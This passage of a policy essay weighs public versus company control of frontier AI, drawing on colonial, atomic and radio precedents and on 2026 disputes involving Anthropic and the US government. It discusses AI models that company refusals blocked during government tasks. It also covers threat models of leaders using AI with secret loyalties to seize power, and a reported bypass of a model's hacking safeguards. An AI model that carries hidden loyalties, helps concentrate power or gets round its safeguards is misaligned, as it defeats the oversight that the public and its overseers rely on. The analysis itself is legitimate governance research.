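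The Company's European soldiers were transferred to the Crown without being asked, and after protests in 1859 about 10,000 of them took their discharge. A government that took over an AI laboratory could lose the laboratory's engineers in the same way. Indians gained no control over the army, because the new minister answered to a Parliament in which they had no vote. Britain kept control until India became independent in 1947.

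### Atomic energy

The American law on atomic energy mostly kept private companies from gaining power over the technology, rather than taking that power from them. The government had paid for the Manhattan Project and already owned its plants and bombs. In August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress gave them to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and barred private companies from competing with it.

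The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissile material in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Anyone who already had some was entitled to compensation. The Commission could lend material to researchers and doctors, but never enough for a weapon. It also owned every plant that produced the material, except research facilities too small to make enough for one bomb "within a reasonable period of time".

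That exception is the closest any of these three governments came to a numerical threshold for private ownership. It depended on what the owner could make, regardless of whether the owner was ahead of or behind other producers. Physicists could work out roughly how much material a bomb needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency now uses eight kilograms as its working figure for plutonium, but nobody can yet give an equivalent figure for AI.

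The law combined strict public ownership with a procedure for relaxing it. Congress wrote that the bomb's military importance was evident but that the effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined", and it expected to revise the law. The Commission had to report when a civilian use became practical, and could license that use only after Congress had 90 days in session to consider the report. The Commission also had to refuse or restrict licences that would encourage a monopoly.

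Congress relaxed the government's control of nuclear technology in two stages. By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, ending the American monopoly, and President Eisenhower wanted private investment in nuclear power. The first stage, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, let companies own reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them.

Private ownership of reactor fuel became legal on 26 August 1964. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) called compulsory state ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The US Atomic Energy Commission had itself proposed the change. Its *Annual Report to Congress of the Atomic Energy Commission for 1964* (1965) estimates that continued ownership might have tied up $3 billion to $4 billion of public money in reactor fuel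 by 1980. The government also needed less new material and was closing four of its fourteen plutonium reactors. Private ownership became compulsory in stages, and after June 1973 power companies had to own their fuel.

In 1964 Congress deleted from the law a finding that state ownership of nuclear material was essential to national defence, but left the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory powers unchanged, according to the legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. Companies could now own the material but still needed licences, and the government kept ownership of weapons. Eighteen years after putting the material under state ownership, Congress had decided that licensing could protect the country from misuse of privately owned material.

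Private companies ran government weapons plants throughout. General Electric operated the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, for almost two decades, under contracts that required frequent inspections. In 1964 the Commission began dividing Hanford's work among several contractors. Contracting let the government own the plants without hiring the people who knew how to run them, but the government still depended on the contractors' skill.

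### Radio after the First World War

Before the First World War, the only important American radio company was a subsidiary of the British firm Marconi. This worried the US Navy, which needed radio to reach its ships. A 1912 law, quoted by the Naval Submarine League, let the president close or take over radio stations in war or public peril, "upon just compensation to the owners". On 7 April 1917, the day after the United States declared war on Germany, the Navy took control of all the stations.

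Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, wanted the government to keep the radio stations it had taken over during the First World War. Howeth (1963), in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, recounts his argument that rival stations interfered with one another and that the government had to hold them before any sign of war. The Navy bought most of the private coastal stations during the war. When Daniels asked a House committee in December 1918 to make the monopoly permanent, Congressman Edmonds accused him of spending public money on a purchase the committee had refused to approve. The Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won control of Congress. The committee unanimously shelved the bill on 16 January 1919, and in March 1920 the government returned the stations that were still privately owned.

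The Navy then looked for a private company it could trust. As Howeth (1963) explains in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*, General Electric was negotiating to give Marconi exclusive use of its alternator, the best long-distance transmitter available. Two naval officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, warned that the deal would give Britain a monopoly of world communications, and in April 1919 they persuaded General Electric to end the talks. General Electric had spent more than $1 million on the alternator and had lost its buyer, so it bought out Marconi's American business and founded the Radio Corporation of America, or RCA, that October.

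RCA's directors had to be American citizens, and foreigners could vote no more than 20% of its stock. A naval officer attended board meetings to present the government's views, but he couldn't overrule the board. The officers had also negotiated a government charter, but Daniels would not sign it because it seemed to create a monopoly.

RCA soon used its position against other American companies. It refused to sell vacuum tubes, an essential part of newer radio sets, to rival operators or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper complained in December 1920, and RCA's chairman, Owen Young, asked him to be patient. The House later ordered an inquiry into the industry. Howeth, a retired naval captain, blames former Marconi staff for RCA's conduct. He may understate the Navy's responsibility, since its own officers had asked for an American monopoly. Public control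 came later by other means. In 1927 Congress gave a new commission the power to license stations, and in 1932 an antitrust settlement made General Electric and Westinghouse give up their stakes in RCA.

### What set off each decision

| | East India Company | Atomic energy | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mutiny of the private army | A new weapon, already in state hands | War, then fear of British control |
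| Timing | 74 years after the Board of Control, 15 months after the mutiny began | One year after Hiroshima | One day after the declaration of war |
| Legal form | Transfer of territory, property and troops, with dividends preserved | State ownership of material and plants, with private contractors | Temporary control and purchases, then a private company with limits on foreign votes |
| Reversal | None before Indian independence | Private reactors in 1954 and private fuel in 1964, but public weapons | Return to private owners in 1920 |

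None of these governments acted simply because one of its own companies had got too far ahead. The radio case comes closest, because the Navy feared that whoever controlled the alternator would dominate world communications. But Bullard and Hooper objected to British dominance and were happy to help an American company dominate instead. Officials in Washington might likewise accept an American AI developer's long lead as long as they considered the company loyal.

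None of these takeovers also had to overcome serious resistance. The East India Company petitioned Parliament against the transfer, then complied. The radio companies gave up their stations to the Navy in wartime, and the atomic plants were already public. These precedents are fairly good evidence about what persuades a legislature to act, but almost no evidence about whether a state could take over a company able to defy it.

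These cases give little reason to hope that governments will act on a forecast. Britain acted only after a disaster, and even after Hiroshima, Congress took a year to pass a law. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, AI time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year. The Navy could take over the radio stations in a day only because Congress had created the power five years earlier. But that power lasted only for the emergency, and Daniels could not make it permanent without Congress. An AI law that set out the grounds for a takeover in advance would allow a similarly quick response, and could also specify when the company would get its property back.

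### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Many people who want the state to own frontier AI compare it to a nuclear weapon. Whether or not the two are similarly dangerous, the 1946 law worked partly because fissile material is scarce and hard to make in secret. In 1964 the United States enriched uranium at three sites, which together had been using 5,250 megawatts of electricity, about the output of five large modern reactors. A private company could hardly have built such a plant unnoticed. The Commission could also take material back from anyone who misused it, and the user would then no longer have it.

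A model's weights are files, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The state can confiscate one copy without knowing whether others exist. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that easy copying can also help governments, because no supplier can withdraw an open-weight model once the state has the weights. Grogan also argued that expensive training no longer gave companies a lasting advantage, but a month later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than any model then on public sale.

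The objection about copying is weaker when a developer keeps its best model internal. That model may exist in only a few data centres, and it needs a lot of chips to run at scale. As long as the developer can prevent theft, the state could control the model much as it controlled plutonium in 1946. But seizing one model would not stop another company from training its own. The 1946 Act applied to everyone in the country, so a true equivalent would restrict all sufficiently powerful training by any company.

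Congress also tried to control nuclear knowledge. The 1946 Act restricted information about making weapons and fissile material, required inventors to report relevant discoveries, and allowed the death penalty for some disclosures meant to harm the United States. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies who were active before the Act passed. Knowledge was harder to guard than nuclear material, and a lead in AI consists largely of knowledge.

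Frontier AI differs from early atomic energy most in its civilian use. In 1946 there was no nuclear power industry, so Congress could forbid private ownership with little economic harm. Frontier AI already has customers throughout the economy, and their payments fund much of its development. The 1964 arrangement, which allowed private ownership under licence but kept weapons under government ownership, suits such an industry much better.

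But that arrangement depended on a physical difference between civilian and military material. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor is a few per cent uranium-235, while a weapon normally needs about 90%, so a company could own fuel without being close to owning a bomb. AI has no such gap, because the coding and reasoning that made Mythos Preview good at hacking also make it useful to a bank or a hospital. A government could restrict who used the hacking ability, but it could not take the military part of the model and leave the civilian part with the company.

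## Whether a government would be a safer holder than a company

A government that takes control of a frontier model gains all of its capabilities, including those that made the company dangerous. Showing that a company has too much power is therefore not enough to justify public control. Advocates also have to show that the transfer would reduce total risk, after counting the chance that officials abuse the system and the harm the transfer itself might cause.

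### A comparative test

Let pC be the chance that a company's leaders abuse the system over some period, and HC the harm if they do. Let pG and HG be the same quantities for the government, and T the expected harm from the transfer. Public control lowers total risk only if

pG × HG + T < pC × HC

The transfer itself could create risks. For example, engineers might resign, spies might copy the model during a hurried move, or the company might use its advantage early because it sees a takeover coming. Dangers that would be equally large under either owner don't affect the comparison. The company's risk should be estimated under the best regulation available, because a licensing law may remove much of the danger without any transfer.

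Suppose that a company's leaders have a 4% chance of seizing power and that the harm would be 100, so the expected harm of private control is 4. Suppose also that officials have a 2% chance, and that the harm would be 120 because they already command an army and would be harder to remove. Their expected harm is 2.4, and if the transfer itself adds 1, the total for public control is 3.4, which makes it safer. If the officials' chance is 3%, the total rises to 4.6 and the company is safer. The company is also safer if the officials' chance stays at 2% but regulation cuts the company's from 4% to 3%.

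These numbers are invented, and nobody can tell a 2% chance of a coup from a 3% one. The inequality is still useful because it shows that a lead affects the risk from either holder. A longer lead makes a company more dangerous, but a government that took over the company would inherit that lead. Which holder would be safer depends on how well other people could restrain each one.

### Who would be most likely to abuse it

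The company executives, heads of state and military officials whom Forethought sees as the likeliest plotters start from different positions.

| | Company executives | Heads of government | Military officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing authority | Staff, models and computers, but nobody outside the company | Civil servants, police and armed forces | Their own units, under civilian orders |
| Legal checks | Courts, regulators, police and the company's board | Courts, the legislature and elections | Civilian superiors, military law and the legislature's control of budgets |
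| Access to forces | None, unless they build, hack or corrupt them | Lawful command | Direct command of some units |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets, and models that few outsiders can examine | Classified information | Classified information |
| Ability to remove opponents | Can dismiss staff and cut off customers | Can dismiss officials and punish companies | Can reassign or discipline subordinates, but not civilian leaders |

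Executives have the best opportunity to corrupt the AI. Forethought considers them the most likely source of secret loyalties, especially once AI has replaced most of their engineers, because no employee would then need to know. But they have no legal authority over soldiers or police, so they could seize power only if their technology were much better than the state's.

A head of government can do a lot of damage with capable AI, even if it is no better than anyone else's. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and insists that it follow presidential directives, with only minimal checks for legality. Some officials resign and the press protests, but AI takes over the work, and the courts give in to pressure and allow it.

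Generals can move troops at once, but they would have to get past civilian leaders and other generals, and they usually can't change how a model is trained. They would be more dangerous if autonomous weapons obeyed whoever held their office, even when the orders were illegal.

While no AI developer is far ahead of the others, executives have little chance of seizing power. A president probably has more, so a government takeover of a developer would probably raise the total risk. As one company's lead grows, the danger from its executives rises from almost nothing and may come to exceed the danger from officials. In a country whose president faced few checks, this would happen late or never.

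A government takeover of the developer could also combine the dangers of company and government control. Engineers working for a president could secretly make the AI loyal to him, and he would already command the army. Forethought warns that a leader who seized power this way might no longer need anyone's support, because AI could replace even the allies who had helped him.

### How a takeover can create the lead

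A government that took over the leading developer because it feared the developer's lead might extend that lead. Officials would probably stop selling the best model for security reasons, so rivals could no longer learn from its answers. They might give the project chips that would otherwise go to other developers. They might even forbid private competition, as Congress did with atomic energy in 1946.

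At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a leader three months ahead is about 1.8 times as capable as its nearest rival. If extra chips cut the leader's doubling time to 2.4 months while its rivals keep doubling every 3.6 months, it will be 5.7 times as capable as that rival a year later. Merging all the developers would go further and leave no domestic rival.

Forethought adds that officials inside a project could demand exclusive access to its best AI on grounds of security or productivity. A government could avoid much of this by controlling only the leading developer and leaving its rivals in business. But the race would then continue, and the government may have taken control in order to end it.

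### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best evidence so far of how an American government treats a frontier developer that refuses its terms. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

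Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that surveillance law had not caught up with AI and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman saying the department wanted to do neither. The dispute was therefore mostly about who should set the limits.

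On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or it might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and other agencies soon did the same.

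The paperwork came after the announcement. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, finished a four-page risk memo one business day later, on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

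### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The case before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concerned a law Congress drafted in 2010, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin found that openly insisting on contract terms was nothing like covert sabotage. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order contractors to boycott the company. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

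The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person" and sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. That court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. The majority accepted that Anthropic could contest the exclusion after it took effect. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain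 Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

The wording of the two laws only partly explains the disagreement, because both courts also asked whether the Pentagon had punished speech. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025, and acted only when negotiations failed. Lin noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years before anyone called them a security risk, and that the punishment came the day after a public refusal. Timing alone can't show whether the Pentagon was punishing speech, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the refusal and the criticism.

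Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier had tied the designation to the contract term, which is good evidence for Katsas's view. But Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors. Neither was necessary to protect a military network, so they look much more like punishment. Both judges could be right about the motive for the measures they each reviewed.

Lin's order is more persuasive about the technical risk. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude mid-operation. Uncontested evidence showed that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped relying on Michael's claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the D.C. hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical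 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her worry is reasonable, but it applies to Anthropic's competitors too.

Claude's refusals are a more specific concern. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. But the one refusal Lin describes involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude at a public health agency, and the version for national security users had fewer restrictions.

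If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain but can't stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still undecided when he wrote on 20 November. The government had appealed against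 Lin's temporary order from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What the dispute shows about each holder

People who distrust companies can point to a firm that limited lawful military operations without a public mandate. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the military. Thayer's brief was the only outside one to support the government in the D.C. case. Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting helps Thayer's argument. Michael said Anthropic would consider exceptions to its two limits, but the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request one. He gave this account in a lawsuit he wanted to win. If it is accurate, the company's executives would have been making military decisions case by case.

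People who distrust governments can point to how the government responded to Anthropic's refusal. As Ball argued, the Pentagon could have just ended the contract, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, though a high estimate also helped its lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the later ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a supply chain risk.

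Several agencies acted within hours on a presidential order that Lin later found to be unlawful retaliation. This should worry anyone who expects civil servants to resist a president's misuse of AI, although cancelling software is much easier to go along with than using force against citizens. But Lin blocked the measures within a month, and the government did not ask for an emergency stay of her order.

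The dispute is better evidence about the government than about the company. Anthropic declined to sell something, which is weak evidence of whether its leaders would try to seize power. The government used its power to punish a company, which is an abuse if Lin is right, but far less serious than a coup.

The dispute does not show that Anthropic had an insurmountable lead. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI soon signed an agreement. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. If the Pentagon had had no comparable supplier, it would more likely have carried out its threat to compel Anthropic.

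But the government did find Anthropic's best model hard to ignore. In April, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, White House officials discussed working with the company. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. Lin's temporary order may have made this easier, but only weeks earlier the president had said the government would never deal with Anthropic again. A company with a much longer lead could probably bargain much harder.

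### Checks that would make public control safer

In the invented example, checks that cut the officials' chance of abuse from 2% to 1% would lower the public side of the inequality to 2.2, compared with 4 for the company. The case for public control therefore depends heavily on the checks that come with it, and the dispute shows where existing checks are weak.

Congress should have to authorise any takeover in a law written for that purpose. Hegseth used laws about supply chain sabotage, and judges still disagree about whether they cover an American company that insists on its terms. In a new law, Congress could specify which systems are covered, what evidence the government needs and which uses are forbidden. The law should also require a vote, because notifying Congress achieved very little. Hegseth sent six identical notices to congressional committees without the required discussion of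 milder measures, and Congress did not ask for more information.

Courts would have to be able to intervene before officials obtained the system. Lin blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the majority again left it to the president and the secretary to weigh the risks. Judges often defer to the executive in wartime, when a president would also find it easiest to justify a takeover. Congress could send every claim to one court, set a deadline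 for its decision and put the burden of proof on the government.

Inspectors should be independent of both the company and the officials who want its system. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic and got an important technical fact wrong. Independent experts might have caught the mistake before the designation. After a takeover, inspectors would also need to check whom the AI had been trained to obey.

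The government should divide command of the system so that no single person can retrain the model, deploy it and give it orders without anyone else's involvement. One body could keep the model's files, another could approve changes to its training, and the armed forces could be limited to running approved copies. These divisions would give no protection if the president could replace everyone involved with loyalists. They would also slow decisions, so the law might let commanders use the AI immediately against an attack and explain their actions to the inspectors within days.

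Public control should also end on a fixed date unless Congress votes to renew it. If officials have a 1% chance of abusing the system each year, the chance of at least one abuse is about 2% over two years but 18% over twenty. The law should specify in advance what happens to the model when control ends, whether it goes back to the company, to several licensed companies or to nobody. Otherwise officials could always argue that no one else was ready to hold it.

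## What forms public control can take and whether they would work

The table lists seven forms of public control, starting with the one that takes least from the owner. It also shows whether each one could deal with dependence (the state cannot do without the firm) or resistance (the state cannot compel the firm).

| Form | What the owner loses | Dependence | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Secrecy | Reveals it | Can reveal it early |
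| Licensing | Freedom to train or release models without permission | No | Can prevent it, but not undo it |
| Compelled access | Freedom to choose customers and terms | Yes, while new models keep arriving | Helps prevent it, because the state has the same tools |
| Export restrictions | Foreign customers and some staff | No | No |
| Equity stake | Some profits, and votes if the shares carry them | No | Only if the shares carry a veto and the firm honours it |
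| Government direction of a private project | Decisions about research and use | Partly, because the state still needs the staff | Can prevent it |
| Full ownership | Everything | Partly, for the same reason | Can prevent it |

None of these forms of control would work if the state ordered them only after a company had reached military superiority and could defeat it. The state would have to rely on what it already had, such as an equally capable copy of the model or guards at the data centres' power supply. Compelled access and licensing could provide these, but only if they had begun well before the company reached superiority.

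### What American law already allows

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 early in the Korean War, lets the president collect information from industry and make companies fill government orders before those of other customers. The Cairo Review notes that President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report safety tests and large computing clusters.

The act may allow much more. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that it also covers the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A president might reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalisation without any change in ownership. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

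The government routinely issues priority orders for products a company already sells, but no court has decided whether the president can order a developer to make a different model. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard imagines a laboratory that hands over its newest model under pressure. The model was trained to refuse some military tasks, and the laboratory replies that the government can't requisition a version without those refusals because none exists. Hegseth's threat to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions might have raised this question if he had carried it out.

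AI time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, so a single delivered model would also quickly lose its value. Compelled access therefore has to cover every new model.

Seizing a company is harder. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution, and the government gave the mills back. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but Truman had not used that power. His lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

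Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A few other laws still let a president take possession of a plant that refuses certain military orders, but nobody has tested whether a data centre or a model would count as such a plant. A president who seized an AI developer without relying on one of these laws would probably lose in court, as Truman did. If Congress passed a law authorising the seizure, his legal position would be much stronger.

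Even then the government would have to pay. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for private property taken for public use, which normally means its market value. Ackerman's plan to give the owners nothing conflicts with settled law. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, roughly what the United States spends on its military in a year. Taking only the model might cost less, but courts would have to put a price on files that no company has ever sold. Licensing would cost the government far less than ownership, because a rule that restricts what owners may do usually requires no compensation.

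### The Claude Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was on general sale, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either one. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the licence requirement applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer.

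In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and some weaker models of its own, and found they could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so others can check its findings.

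On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

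The government has well-established power to control exports of software and technology, but two parts of this order were new. It treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the department had done so. It also treated remote use as an export, though the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not one. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department control remote access, which suggests that existing law may not allow it. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the suit was still pending when the department lifted the order.

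The order also fit poorly with the government's own policy. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that an executive order President Trump had signed ten days earlier expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or permit requirements for AI models. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Such a request may be as effective as an order, but it leaves very little to challenge in court.

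Anthropic disagreed with the order in public but obeyed it the same day, which is good evidence that it had not reached the point of resistance. But the order did not address exclusive access and probably made it worse, because it did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using models that its customers and rivals could not. A government worried about one developer's military lead would instead want outsiders to keep their access and the developer's own use to be inspected.

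### Federal ownership stakes

On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in leading AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund, to which OpenAI would donate shares. Anthropic was not taking part. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that by July Altman was suggesting that each leading company give 5% of its equity to US sovereign funds.

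Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) quotes an estimate that 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion. Its writer, Mike Masnick, saw the plan as a payment to stop Trump from attacking the companies. Such plans were still proposals in July, and Anthropic's share filing in October gave no public official a vote.

A 5% stake would give the public some of the profits but almost no control. At Anthropic the founders' special share carries 50.1% of most votes, so 5% of the ordinary votes would be about 2.5% of the total. Control depends much more on the terms of a stake than on its size. In 2025 the government took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel but promised to vote with the board on most matters. At US Steel it holds a single "golden share", which gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden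 share in an AI developer could carry a veto over training runs or secret internal models, and it would cost the public almost nothing.

Ordinary shares could even weaken regulation. If blocking a dangerous release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4 billion. Officials would also have a financial reason to favour the companies they part-owned over a rival that had declined to join.

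### Control by many small steps

Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in 2024 that American control of AI would come through many partial measures. It called this "soft nationalisation", using the phrase more broadly than Thierer does. The thirteen kinds of measures it listed were predictions, not recommendations. They included government oversight of management, limits on customers, security rules for staff, and control over computing power.

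Convergence reasoned that the government wants control over only a few things, such as hacking, weapons and what reaches China, and can get it without owning anything. Full nationalisation would also be very disruptive. Google and Microsoft are worth more than $1 trillion each and have built AI into the rest of their businesses, so separating out the AI would hurt shareholders and start an enormous legal fight. Convergence therefore expected the government to take full ownership only as a last resort.

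These obstacles seem large mainly when a government sees AI as an ordinary industry. A government that thought a company was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might find the money and change the law. Convergence allows for this, but expects officials to spend roughly two to five years trying partial measures as their concern grows. That would be slow given the pace of AI progress METR measured.

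So far 2026 has mostly gone as Convergence predicted. The Cairo Review describes a similar escalation, in which officials first demand information, then make some training and releases conditional on permission, and finally integrate the companies into classified work. Congress is moving in the same direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence before any release of an advanced model. The White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

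Most of the government's interventions in 2026 concerned what companies released or what the military bought, so, like Amodei's testing plan, they do not cover models used only inside the companies. One rule that covers internal use would do more to prevent resistance than several more restrictions on sales.

### A single project under government direction

Hastings-Woodhouse studies the other extreme, in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether this is likely or desirable, and asks how to make such a project less dangerous.

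She proposes seven safety features. The first is a system for passing warnings upwards. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever effective computing power rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would go through a channel based on CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff could also dissent through a representative who kept their names secret.

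The second feature is a set of pause rules that both staff and leaders could trigger. The third is a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or reject new training runs. The fourth is internal auditing, with a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. The fifth is a geopolitics division that would follow foreign progress and plan for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

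The last two features deal with slowing AI development. One team would develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement to limit AI, perhaps through controls built into chips. The project would also need a plan for automated research, and the board would limit what AI systems could do in it without people.

Hastings-Woodhouse based these features on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Such interviews are good for collecting ideas and finding gaps in a plan, but they can't show that the features would work. Nobody has run a project like this, and a safeguard that experts agree on can still fail under pressure from a president.

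Of the seven, the board matters most to the question of who holds the lead, because its authority would come from Congress. Project leaders could ignore an auditor's warning, but they would break the law by starting a training run the board had rejected. This protection would be much weaker if the president could dismiss the board's members at will, as the Supreme Court has increasingly allowed at other agencies.

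### What a takeover would leave

jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, doubts that a government could take one over and keep it at the frontier. In the thought experiment, officials force a laboratory to remove a model's refusals. Staff stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Investors begin to worry about political risk, and the government has to guarantee the company's computing contracts in exchange for board seats. It ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

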